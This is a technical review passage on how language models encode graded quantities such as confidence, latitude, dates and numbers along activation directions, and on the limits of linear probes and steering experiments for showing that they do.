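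In this second network, each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied the activation sizes from one input's neurons onto another's. The output always identified the input whose neurons received the copied sizes, so the choice of neurons encodes which input is active, and the sizes can encode its value. The output is smaller than that value, with an average slope of 0.81, so an input of 0.5 gives an output of about 0.4. Larger outputs would cause more interference in the many outputs that should be zero. Because the slope is almost the same for every input, a later layer could correct it by multiplying by 1.23, but this would also amplify the interference.

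What a network preserves also depends on its task. Gibson's *Neural networks learn bloom filters* describes a similar small network that receives continuous inputs but only has to report which ones are active, regardless of their size. The network learned a discrete code. Language models face some tasks that depend on the size of a feature and others that depend only on whether it is present. A model that only has to detect whether a review is positive doesn't need to use dimensions to represent how positive it is.

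## Confidence and probability along a direction

Even a yes-or-no concept can need a graded signal, because the text may not make clear whether the concept applies. If the projection encodes confidence, it is an increasing function of the probability P that the model assigns to the concept. The two natural candidates for this function are P itself and the log-odds of P, which space the same probabilities differently.

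### Log-odds and additive evidence

The log-odds of P are log(P/(1 − P)), which is zero when P is 0.5. A logistic probe with weights w and offset b converts an activation x into the probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Dividing P by 1 − P leaves e^(w·x + b), so

log(P/(1 − P)) = w·x + b

The probe's log-odds, or logit, are a linear function of the activation. This follows from the probe's formula, so it is not evidence about the model.

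A better reason to expect log-odds inside a model is that evidence adds up in them. If observations x₁, x₂, … are independent once one knows which of two hypotheses A and B is true, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(A | all x) / P(B | all x)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | A) / P(xᵢ | B)]

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) derives a more general version, in which each term also depends on the earlier observations.

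Suppose a film review is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the words "gripping" and "tender" are each nine times as common in positive reviews. After "gripping", the odds of a positive review are 9 to 1, and after both words they are 81 to 1. The probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.988, and the log-odds go from 0 to 2.2 to 4.4. Each word adds 2.2 to the log-odds whatever came before it, so a layer can write the same vector for each word and the residual stream will sum them. If the activation were linear in probability instead, the layer would have to write 0.4 for the first word and 0.088 for the second, so its output would have to depend on the running total. Simple addition counts some of the evidence twice and makes the model overconfident if positive reviewers who write "gripping" are especially likely to write "tender" too.

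The two codes differ most near certainty:

| Probability | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.85 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

If the activation along a direction is linear in probability, it changes more than four times as much between 0.5 and 0.9 as between 0.9 and 0.99, whereas if it is linear in log-odds, the second change is slightly larger. Between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, log-odds are almost linear in probability, so an experiment that uses only examples in that range cannot distinguish the two encodings.

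The choice of probe can also impose a scale on the projection. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) fits a linear probe by minimizing the squared error between its output and a label of 0 or 1, then clips the output to that range. Between those limits, the predicted probability is linear in the projection, whereas a logistic probe on the same activations makes the log-odds linear. Finding out which is right requires comparing the probes' errors on new examples, including near-certain ones.

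### Concept directions and next-word log-odds

At the model's output, log-odds follow from the softmax. In a paper that preceded the work on categories of nouns, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider pairs of words that differ in one binary concept, such as "king" and "queen" or the French "roi" and "reine". They assume that subtracting the first word's output vector from the second's gives a positive multiple of the same direction d for every pair. Write the difference for one pair as αd. The softmax makes the log-odds of two words equal to the difference between their scores, so for a final activation h,

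log [P(queen) / P(king)] = α(h·d)

The projection onto d is therefore proportional to the log-odds of the feminine word, but α can differ between pairs, so the same projection can correspond to different probabilities even in this idealized case. For example, if α were 0.5 for the English pair and 1.5 for the French one, a projection of 2 would mean a 73% probability of "queen" over "king" and a 95% probability of "reine" over "roi".

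Park and colleagues also prove that adding a suitable vector raises the log-odds of the target concept without changing those of concepts that can vary independently of it. In Llama 2 7B, the word pairs for 26 of the 27 concepts they tested shared a direction far more than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. When they added the male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" became more likely than "king", while the log-odds of "King" against "king" barely changed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* extends the objection about ubiquitous orthogonality to this paper too, but the objection doesn't affect the formula above, which follows from the softmax.

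The formula applies only to binary concepts that can be read off the next word, and only to the activation after the last layer, where entropy neurons have already affected confidence. The probability is conditional on the next word being one of the two words in the pair. If a model is prompted to judge whether a statement is true, the formula gives the log-odds of "true" against "false" as the next word, which may not match anything that a middle layer stores about the statement.

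In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give two explanations for why the word pairs share a direction, using a simplified setting in which a set of binary concepts determines each word. Their first theorem assumes that changing one concept changes the model's log-odds by the same amount in every context that leaves the concept open. The difference vectors for that concept must then be parallel, apart from components that don't affect the log-odds in those contexts. Independent concepts satisfy the theorem's assumption, but Jiang and colleagues call it stringent for real language.

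Their second theorem drops the condition and relies on training instead. If the context settles a concept, some words have a probability of zero, and the model has to push their log-odds toward minus infinity. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a simplified version of this task, with the context vectors held fixed, aligns the difference vectors of all pairs. This supports linear directions but makes the size of a projection harder to interpret. The loss in their theorem keeps falling as the projections grow, so their size depends partly on how long training lasts.

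### Belief states

Some of the best evidence from inside the network favors a code that is linear in probability. It comes from *hidden Markov models*, random processes that move between unseen states and emit tokens. An observer who knows the process can use the tokens so far to compute the *belief state*, which lists the exact probability of each state.

One such process repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 0, it was either the fixed 0 or a random bit, and the fixed 0 is twice as likely. The next token is therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 1 follows, the observer knows that a random bit comes next. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start and after 01, but after 01 the observer also knows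 that the token after next will be 0, so belief states contain more than next-token probabilities.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes and fitted a linear regression from activations to the exact belief states. For a process with three states, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression recovered this fractal from a 64-dimensional residual stream. It also recovered the fractal when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predicted points all collapsed to the center of the triangle.

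In a second process, several belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. But the regression onto belief states worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one vector, so no single layer had a direction that gave the belief-state probabilities.

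One reason to encode beliefs as probabilities instead of log-odds is that the probability of the next token is an average of its probabilities under each hidden state, weighted by the beliefs, so a network can compute it from linear beliefs with one matrix. Another is that certainty has a finite value as a probability but infinite log-odds. A linear code isn't inevitable, though, since a transformer built by hand solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) traces the geometry to attention heads, which perform only part of Bayesian updating, and do so in parallel.

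Large language models show a similar pattern for processes that appear only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes on the last quarter of each sequence recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and recovered the next-token log-probabilities about as well. When Balcells and colleagues shifted activations beyond roughly the first third of the layers toward a different belief state, later layers usually contained the log-probabilities implied by the new belief, and the output also moved toward them. Shifting activations toward random beliefs had no such effect.

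Plausibly, the model first represents beliefs as probabilities and takes logarithms later, to compute scores for the softmax. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can work this way, with one block averaging the predictions of several hypotheses and another approximating the logarithm. The experiments by Balcells and colleagues are consistent with this order but don't establish it, partly because their belief states include the next-token probabilities as a component. The experiments also compare beliefs about hidden states with log-probabilities of tokens, so they don't show whether the beliefs themselves fit better as probabilities or as log-odds.

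Ordinary text is a harder test because nobody knows the right probabilities. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by using a hidden Markov model to steer one language model as it writes, then training a second model on that text. A ridge regression on the second model's activations recovered a noisier version of the beliefs that an observer with access to the steered model would hold.

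### Evidence that only normalization counts

A log-odds code would let a network accumulate evidence, but attention computes averages, which don't grow with the number of items. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, show how a network can overcome this limit. They trained 45 transformers with about 4,000 parameters each on groups of three symbols. One symbol, the parent, is positive or negative, and two child symbols each match it with a fixed probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. At a match probability of 0.8, one positive child gives log-odds of 1.39 that the parent is positive, and two give 2.77.

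After attention, the projection onto the belief direction was about the same for one positive child as for two, and about zero when the children disagreed. So the raw projection encoded which way the evidence pointed but not how strong it was. The final LayerNorm produced most of the difference in strength. The activation vector was shorter after two children than after one, so LayerNorm divided it by a smaller number and the log-odds rose. For combinations that the models had not seen in training, the vector shrank only 67% as much as usual, and the log-odds fell short of the correct value.

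Mohammadpour and Franke then added multiples of the belief direction after attention. This changed the predictions for the parent and for an unseen child together, in the relation Bayes' rule requires. The direction therefore carries the model's belief, although a researcher who looked only at raw projections would conclude that the second child made no difference. Much larger models may use other mechanisms.

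### Truth directions

Research on confidence in language models grew partly out of the search for a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and found that their activations for true and false statements formed separate clusters. In the larger models, probes trained on one topic worked on others. For example, one trained on comparisons between numbers reached over 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

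They also checked that the direction doesn't just track how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. Among negated vocabulary statements, truth and log-probability had a correlation of −0.89. On sets with such negative correlations, probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones.

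The method used to fit a direction affects its size as well as its angle. Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with the difference between the average true and average false activations. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel features that overlap with truth, which helps it classify but can turn it away from the direction the model uses. In one test on Llama 2 13B, they scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. They measured the effect on a scale where 1 means the model treats false statements as true with full confidence. The difference of averages scored 0.85 and logistic regression scored 0.33, even though the two classified about equally well.

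All the curated statements were clear-cut, so the experiments provide little evidence about confidence. Activations would form two separate clusters if their size encoded only whether a feature is present, but also if it encoded degrees of confidence and the model were sure of nearly every statement.

### Do probe scores track calibrated confidence?

A score is *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. This is stricter than ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a direction computed from only 50 question-and-answer examples gives a random correct answer a higher projection than a random incorrect one 69% of the time. That beats the model's own log-probabilities, but the figure measures only order, so halving every projection would not change it.

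Miao and Ungar (2026) come closer to testing size in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They had models answer each question 50 times and fitted ridge regressions to predict how often the answers were correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, the projection onto the best direction had a correlation of 0.80 with this accuracy, and the probe's R² on new questions reached 0.55. The projection is therefore clearly graded, but a correlation doesn't establish calibration, and accuracy differs from confidence. A model that answers "Sydney" all 50 times when asked for the capital of Australia has an accuracy of zero but shows no doubt. Agreement among the 50 answers would better measure the model's confidence.

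The confidence that a model states in words lies along another direction. Miao and Ungar predicted it with an R² of 0.85, and the cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04. When they instead computed the directions from differences of averages, the cosine depended on the prompt. It reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same response. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly finds a cosine of −0.01 between the direction for correctness and the one separating questions a model answers from those it declines. A projection that tracks one of these quantities well can be nearly useless for predicting the others.

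Linear probes seem well suited to predicting correctness. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also tried nonlinear probes and found that linear ones consistently did best. However, *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) finds that probes on raw activations do well on questions like those in their training set, but that simpler summary features hold up better on other datasets. If a given projection always corresponded to the same probability, the same probe weights and offset should work across datasets.

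### The probe's uncertainty and the model's

A probe's output of 70% may reflect the probe's uncertainty about the label rather than the model's. Suppose a model stores only whether a statement is true, as 10 for true and 0 for false, and interference adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. If half the statements are true, the correct log-odds for a projection x are 2.5(x − 5). A logistic probe will learn this line and be perfectly calibrated, giving a projection of 7 a probability of 99.3%. With a standard deviation of 4, the same projection gets 78%. The model stores truth the same way in both cases, and only the noise differs. A probe can therefore be calibrated and have linear log-odds even if the model stores no confidence along the direction.

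The training set also affects the probe's scores. If 90% of the examples are true instead of 50%, the log-odds rise by 2.2 for every activation. If a probe can separate its training examples perfectly, as it nearly always can with 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, larger weights always reduce its loss. The penalty on the weights then determines whether a given activation scores 3 or 30. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) adds that a probe trained only on questions that are easy for the model won't learn to recognize the model's uncertainty.

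*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) addresses part of this problem by fitting a distribution of possible classifiers. If they all give an example a probability of about 50%, the label is ambiguous given the activation. If half give a probability near 100% and half near 0%, the training data has too few similar examples. An ordinary probe outputs 50% in both cases. The method separates a lack of training data from ambiguity, but it doesn't distinguish ambiguity caused by the probed model's uncertainty from ambiguity caused by interference.

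Another check is whether a probe's values are coherent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that degrees of belief should at least roughly obey the rules of probability, so the values for a statement and its negation should add up to about 1. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to pairs of statements by measuring how far a probe's values are from any single joint distribution. The first paper acknowledges that coherence alone is too weak a test. A probe for what the author of a text believes, rather than what the model believes, could also pass it.

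Interventions are more informative because they don't depend on the probe's labels. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* computes a direction in Gemma 3 27B from 25 answers with high confidence (0.64 on average) and 25 with low confidence (0.29). All 50 answers were correct, so the direction cannot simply separate right from wrong. The model declined fewer questions when the direction was added and more when it was subtracted. However, the paper selected the answers using the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the direction may partly encode readiness to answer.

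A stricter experiment would fit a direction on statements that the model is sure about and then apply it, without refitting, to statements with known probabilities, such as "The next ball will be red" for urns with different mixtures. If the projection at 0.5 is set to zero, a log-odds code would put a probability of 0.99 about 2.1 times as far out as 0.9, and a probability code only 1.2 times as far. A presence code would give two clusters, with no steady progression between them. Repeating the test with uncertainty from another source, such as unreliable witnesses, would show whether the projection follows the probability or just the numbers in the prompt.

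## Places and dates read out by linear probes

Latitudes and dates are easier to test than confidence because anyone can look up the correct values. Under the scalar reading, if a language model stores latitude as a position along a direction, the projection onto that direction should equal mv + c for a place at latitude v, where m and c are constants. Linear probes predict places and dates well, but they could do so even if the model stored no such scale.

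### Six datasets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six sets of names with known coordinates or dates. They ran each name through Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. For each layer, they fitted a ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude or the date from these activations. The table gives R² on held-out names for a layer 60% of the way through each model. The last column gives R² for a nonlinear network with 256 neurons, used instead of the linear probe.

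| Names | Number | Target | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
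| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The death dates span 3,000 years, the release dates 70 years and the headline dates 10 years. The test set for songs, films and books contains only creators absent from the training set, so a probe cannot do well by learning when a particular band was active.

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Asking the model for the location or date made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably. Across all 18 combinations of model and dataset, the nonlinear probe was never more than 0.02 better than the linear one and was sometimes worse. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them.

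Two of their other results suggest that the order of the values is easier to find than the values themselves. When they fitted probes to only the first few principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), the rank correlation with the true values rose much faster than R² as they added components. A few directions were enough to put names in roughly the right order, but the probe needed more to convert that order into degrees or years. They also fitted probes with one type of item left out, such as books. For release dates in the 70B model, the error on the missing type rose by 70%, but the rank correlation stayed high. The order carries over to the missing type but the zero point shifts, as it would if the probe dated every book 20 years too late.

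### The group-average objection

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own results. A model might have a separate feature for each country and no representation of latitude at all. Suppose the features for Norway, Spain and Kenya have orthogonal unit directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, and every place has the value 1 on its own country's feature and 0 on the others. A probe with the weights

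w = 65d₁ + 40d₂ + 0d₃

then gives every place in Norway a latitude of 65, every place in Spain 40, and every place in Kenya 0. The model stores only presence, and the probe supplies the scale.

A probe that only identifies which country a place is in can still score very well. If the latitudes in a dataset have a variance of 100, and 90 of that is variance between countries, then guessing the country's average latitude for every place leaves a mean squared error of 10. R² is then 1 − 10/100 = 0.90, although the probe cannot tell the north of any country from the south. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude in the world dataset lies between countries. Country averages therefore reach an R² of 0.96, which is higher than the 0.91 reached by the probe on the largest Llama 2 model.

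For years of death, predicting each date from the average for its century gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding. This is less of a problem than it is with countries, because a century is itself a rough date, while a country indicates a rough latitude only if one already knows the map. A model that kept the centuries in order along a direction would have a coarse timeline, so the objection applies only if the order comes from the probe.

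Barenholtz repeated the analysis on Llama 2 7B and measured how well the probe ordered places within the same country. The correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For years of death within the same century, it was only 0.12. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for the place's country raised R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93, so the probe's distinctions within countries added more error than they removed.

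The activations do contain finer information, though. Barenholtz removed everything in them that country membership could linearly predict and fitted a new probe to the rest. Its R² was at most 0.01, but its correlation within countries was higher than before, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe presumably made little use of this information because almost all the variance in latitude and longitude lay between countries. The same procedure with centuries in place of countries gave a correlation of only 0.13, so there is little sign of a timeline finer than a century.

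### Leaving out countries, continents and centuries

A probe that relies on country features has no weight for a country missing from its training data, so it cannot place that country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. They measured *proximity error*, the share of all names whose predicted position is closer to the correct answer than the prediction for the name itself. Zero is perfect, and random predictions score 0.5. In the 70B model, the average errors were:

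| Group left out | Error when the group is in the training data | Error when it is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (deaths) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (releases) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probes located countries left out of their training data far better than chance, but they mostly got only the rough direction from the training average right, not the distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of membership features could also explain the result. For example, a feature for southern Africa would place Botswana near its neighbors even if the probe's training data included no places there.

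The probe did much better on dates. Leaving a century out of the training data barely changed the error, which is hard to explain if each century has its own unrelated feature. But the probe could still estimate dates reasonably well for a century between two it was trained on by using features that span several centuries, so a stricter test is to predict dates outside the training range.

Barenholtz tested probes by leaving out whole continents, and separately by dividing the deaths into five periods and leaving out one at a time. With continents left out, the probe on Llama 2 7B did worse than always guessing the overall average, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. For the Americas, the median error in longitude was about 150 degrees, roughly the difference in longitude between New York and Delhi. A probe aligned with a single direction that encoded longitude on an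 evenly spaced scale for the whole world would pass this test, so either the model has no such direction or ridge regression does not isolate it.

For dates of death, the R² was 0.19 when whole periods were left out of training, compared with 0.78 on a random split. The errors were largest at the ends of the range, with a median of 337 years for deaths after 1815 and 509 years for deaths before 1151. For the three middle periods, the median errors were 97 to 133 years, close to the 101 years on a random split. The probe can interpolate between the dates it was trained on but can't extrapolate beyond them, so the scalar reading doesn't hold outside the training range.

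Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, asked which functions of a date or location a linear probe can predict best, instead of fixing the target in advance. For dates, the method searches for a smooth function f and probe weights w that bring f(year) as close as possible to w·h + b, where h is the activation. It then repeats the search for functions uncorrelated with those already found. For release dates from 1950 to 2020 in Llama 2 7B, the best function at every layer was nearly the year itself, so an evenly spaced year is a natural quantity to read from this model, at least over those 70 years. The probe could also predict several curved functions of the year. After a rotation that made the top five functions easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades. For US places, many of the rotated functions picked out individual states, and the best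 function before rotation was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude.

These results fit a conjecture by Gurnee and Tegmark that models represent a place as a weighted combination of nearby reference points at several levels of detail, such as a continent, a country and a state. The size of each component would indicate how close the place is to that reference point. A projection onto the latitude direction would give latitude as a weighted sum of many such components.

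### Spelling and word statistics as baselines

A probe could also succeed because the names reveal the answer. "Iowa's Dallas County" contains its state, and many other names are in a recognizable language. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well spelling alone predicts the same targets, using counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name and no language model. The last column of the table shows how much of the variance left unexplained by spelling the 70B model's linear probe explains. This is (R² − s)/(1 − s), where R² is the probe's and s is the R² from spelling alone.

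| Target | R² from spelling alone | Share of the rest that the 70B probe explains |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 4% |
| Year of death | 0.60 | 58% |
| Release date | 0.16 | 86% |
| Headline date | 0.45 | 54% |

Predicting the locations of world places from spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61, which makes the probe's 0.9 less impressive. For New York, the probe on the 7B model does worse than spelling alone, so there is no evidence of a city map beyond borough names and street numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models could eventually form such maps because the 70B model did better than the smaller ones, but Garg points out that the larger model may just use the same cues better. Release dates provide the strongest evidence that probes read out information not available from spelling.

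Another baseline uses word statistics. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the rough layout of cities from how often news articles mentioned them together. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. Gurnee and Tegmark considered that study limited because it used small models and only a few hundred cities. Barenholtz has since tested fixed word vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's data by averaging the vectors of the words in each name. The R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for world coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, depending on the set of vectors.

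The vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for names of western places are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue". Although none of these words refers to a longitude, their similarity to a place name can have a correlation of up to 0.45 with one of the place's coordinates. A projection onto a probe's longitude direction could therefore measure how strongly a name is associated with certain kinds of text.

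Averaged word vectors are the same for Paris in France and Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which are still fixed but belong to one specific place or person. Probes on these vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for years of death, compared with about 0.89 and 0.82 for Llama 2 7B on the same items. The small gap in R² for coordinates corresponds to a large difference in median error, which was 2,448 km for the article vectors and 758 km for Llama 2. The comparison favors the article vectors in one respect, since each is already tied to the right place or person, while Llama 2 has to infer the identity from the name. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, the main source of the place data.

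Barenholtz concludes only that accurate probes cannot distinguish a map from a rich set of word associations. Language models may still have a map, and could well build one out of such associations. Where the information comes from matters less for interpreting an activation's size than whether equal distances give equal steps along the direction, and neither baseline tests that.

### Changing the stated birth year

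Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on one neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B whose activation had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model prompts about a famous song, film and book, each ending in "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. Holding the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade in every case. But when they turned the neuron off on ordinary Wikipedia text, the words whose predictions worsened the most were mostly parts of song and album titles, so the neuron does more than track release dates.

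Heinzerling and Inui, whose edits to Karl Popper's birth year illustrated the difference between order and spacing, tested six properties systematically. Their probes predict the value the model outputs when prompted, whether or not it is correct. For studying the model, this value is a better target than the true one, because a confidently wrong answer still reflects what the model represents.

They found directions with *partial least squares*, which works in steps:

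1. Find the direction along which the activations covary most with the stated values. Each entry of the activation gets a weight proportional to its covariance with the values. If one entry rises by 2 units per century of birth year and another falls by 1, the direction is proportional to (2, −1).
2. Remove the part of the activations that this first component explains.
3. Repeat on the remainder to get a second component, then a third, and so on.
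4. Predict the stated value from the projections onto all the components.

Partial least squares finds directions that covary with birth year, while principal component analysis finds the directions of largest variance, whether or not they relate to birth year. With 1,000 people and seven components, partial least squares predicted the birth years stated by Llama 2 13B with an R² of 0.91. For most properties and models, two or three components achieved 80% of the best R² and two to six achieved 95%, so a birth year takes up few dimensions, but usually more than one.

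Heinzerling and Inui edited the activations in five neighboring layers by adding a multiple of one component's direction at the end of the name and up to three tokens around it. They had no principled way to choose the multiples, so they used 80 steps covering the range they had observed in the training data. For 100 new people or places per property, they computed the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the value the model stated. The averages for Llama 2 13B were 0.90 for the year a person began working, 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

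A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how well the model's answers followed an edit. Elevation was the hardest property to predict, with an R² of 0.43, but one of the easiest to change. Every other property had an R² of at least 0.79, including longitude, which was the hardest to change. Longitude poses an extra difficulty, though, because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific.

A rank correlation tests only whether the change is monotonic, not whether it is *calibrated*, meaning that an edit meant to add 50 years adds 50 years. Four edits of increasing size could produce the years 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940 in one model and 1903, 1904, 1990 and 2600 in another, and both sequences would have a rank correlation of 1. A test of calibration would first estimate the scale from unedited activations. If the projection rises by 0.2 per year of birth in those activations, adding 10 units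 should make the answer 50 years later for any person. Heinzerling and Inui did not report such a test, and the jumps in Popper's birth year suggest that their edits would fail it.

Modell's steering experiment comes closer, because each edit has a target year. The three best functions of the year define a curve in activation space, with one vector for each year from 1950 to 2020. Modell added 100 times the vector for a chosen year at the end of a title and measured the probability that Llama 2 7B would give a release date within two years of the target. Across 1,400 songs, films and books, the edits had some success, though this depended heavily on the target year. They worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from layer 20 on.

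Heinzerling and Inui add one vector in different amounts, so the amount has to determine the year. Modell uses a different vector for each year and always multiplies it by 100, so the year depends mainly on the vector's direction. If dates lie on a curve, moving far enough along a straight line leads to activations that don't correspond to any year, which may explain some of the jumps. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same examples.

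### Compressed time scales

Most of the results above come from Llama 2 models, which date from 2023. Work on somewhat newer models has looked at how they space out years, and it suggests that they compress the distant past. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. In most of them, the best of three formulas for the distance between two years on the same side of the present was

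|log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j||

On this scale, 2015 and 2005 are 0.69 apart, because they are 10 and 20 years from 2025. 1825 and 1815 are also ten years apart, but only 0.05 apart on the scale. When the prompts asked about numbers instead of years, most models' ratings fitted a logarithmic scale that starts from zero. The compression toward the present therefore depends on treating "1825" as a date, and it was clearer in larger models. The researchers fixed the reference year at 2025. A rougher estimate from the ratings gave 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and about 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B.

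Because a model might space its ratings differently from its activations, Li and colleagues also identified neurons that respond more strongly to a number labeled as a year than to the same number without that label. In several models, the average activation of these neurons was lowest near a particular year and rose in both directions from it. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 predicted the activations for past years with an R² of 0.76. With a logarithmic code, going from 10 to 20 years ago changes the activation as much as going from 200 to 400 years ago. An activation of a given size could also correspond to two years, one past and one future. The evidence is weaker for other layers and for smaller models. The inputs were also written years, not names of people or works.

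This is consistent with the accurate linear probes on Llama 2. Over most of the 70 years in Modell's data, an even scale is hard to tell from a mildly compressed one. A ridge probe with thousands of weights can also straighten an uneven scale. If a model had one feature per decade, with wide gaps between recent decades and narrow gaps between old ones, the probe could still give each feature the correct date as its weight. Its output would be evenly spaced even though the distances in activation space were not. Finding out how a model itself spaces the years requires choosing a direction without fitting it to the dates, then plotting the projections against the year.

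A direction that responds to years may also encode something coarser than a date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) looked for the part of OLMo2-7B's activations that sets verb tense after phrases such as "In 1950, there" or "In 3000, there". The method learns a small subspace and tests it by replacing its contents with those from a prompt about another year. For years from 1000 to 4000, the paper found that such a subspace carries a "year-type" that determines the tense. Swapping in activations from "In summary there" did not work, so the subspace is specific to years. But the choice between "was" and "will be" depends only on whether a year is past or future, so a projection within this subspace could take the same value for 1200 and 1950 and still produce the correct tense.

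## Whether numbers and counts lie on a line or a curve

Numbers allow a stricter test of spacing than dates do, because an internal value that is off by one gives the wrong answer to a sum such as 37 + 38. Researchers have proposed that language models store a number as a position on a line, as the logarithm of its value, as separate digits, or as points on several circles. Each proposal has some support, and one activation vector can contain more than one of these codes.

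### Four ways to encode 37 and 38

A value code puts the number x along a single direction d, so h = x·d. A logarithmic code uses h = log₂(x)·d. A digit code gives each decimal place its own plane and stores the digit t as the point (cos 36t°, sin 36t°), so the ten digits sit 36° apart on a circle. A helix combines a straight line with circles of several periods T:

h = x·c + Σ [cos(360°x/T)·u_T + sin(360°x/T)·v_T]

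where c, u_T and v_T are fixed vectors and the sum runs over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

| Code | 37 | 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 37 | 38 |
| Logarithm | 5.209 | 5.248 |
| Digits | tens at 108°, units at 252° | tens at 108°, units at 288° |
| Helix, line | 37 | 38 |
| Helix, circles with T = 2, 5, 10, 100 | 180°, 144°, 252°, 133.2° | 0°, 216°, 288°, 136.8° |

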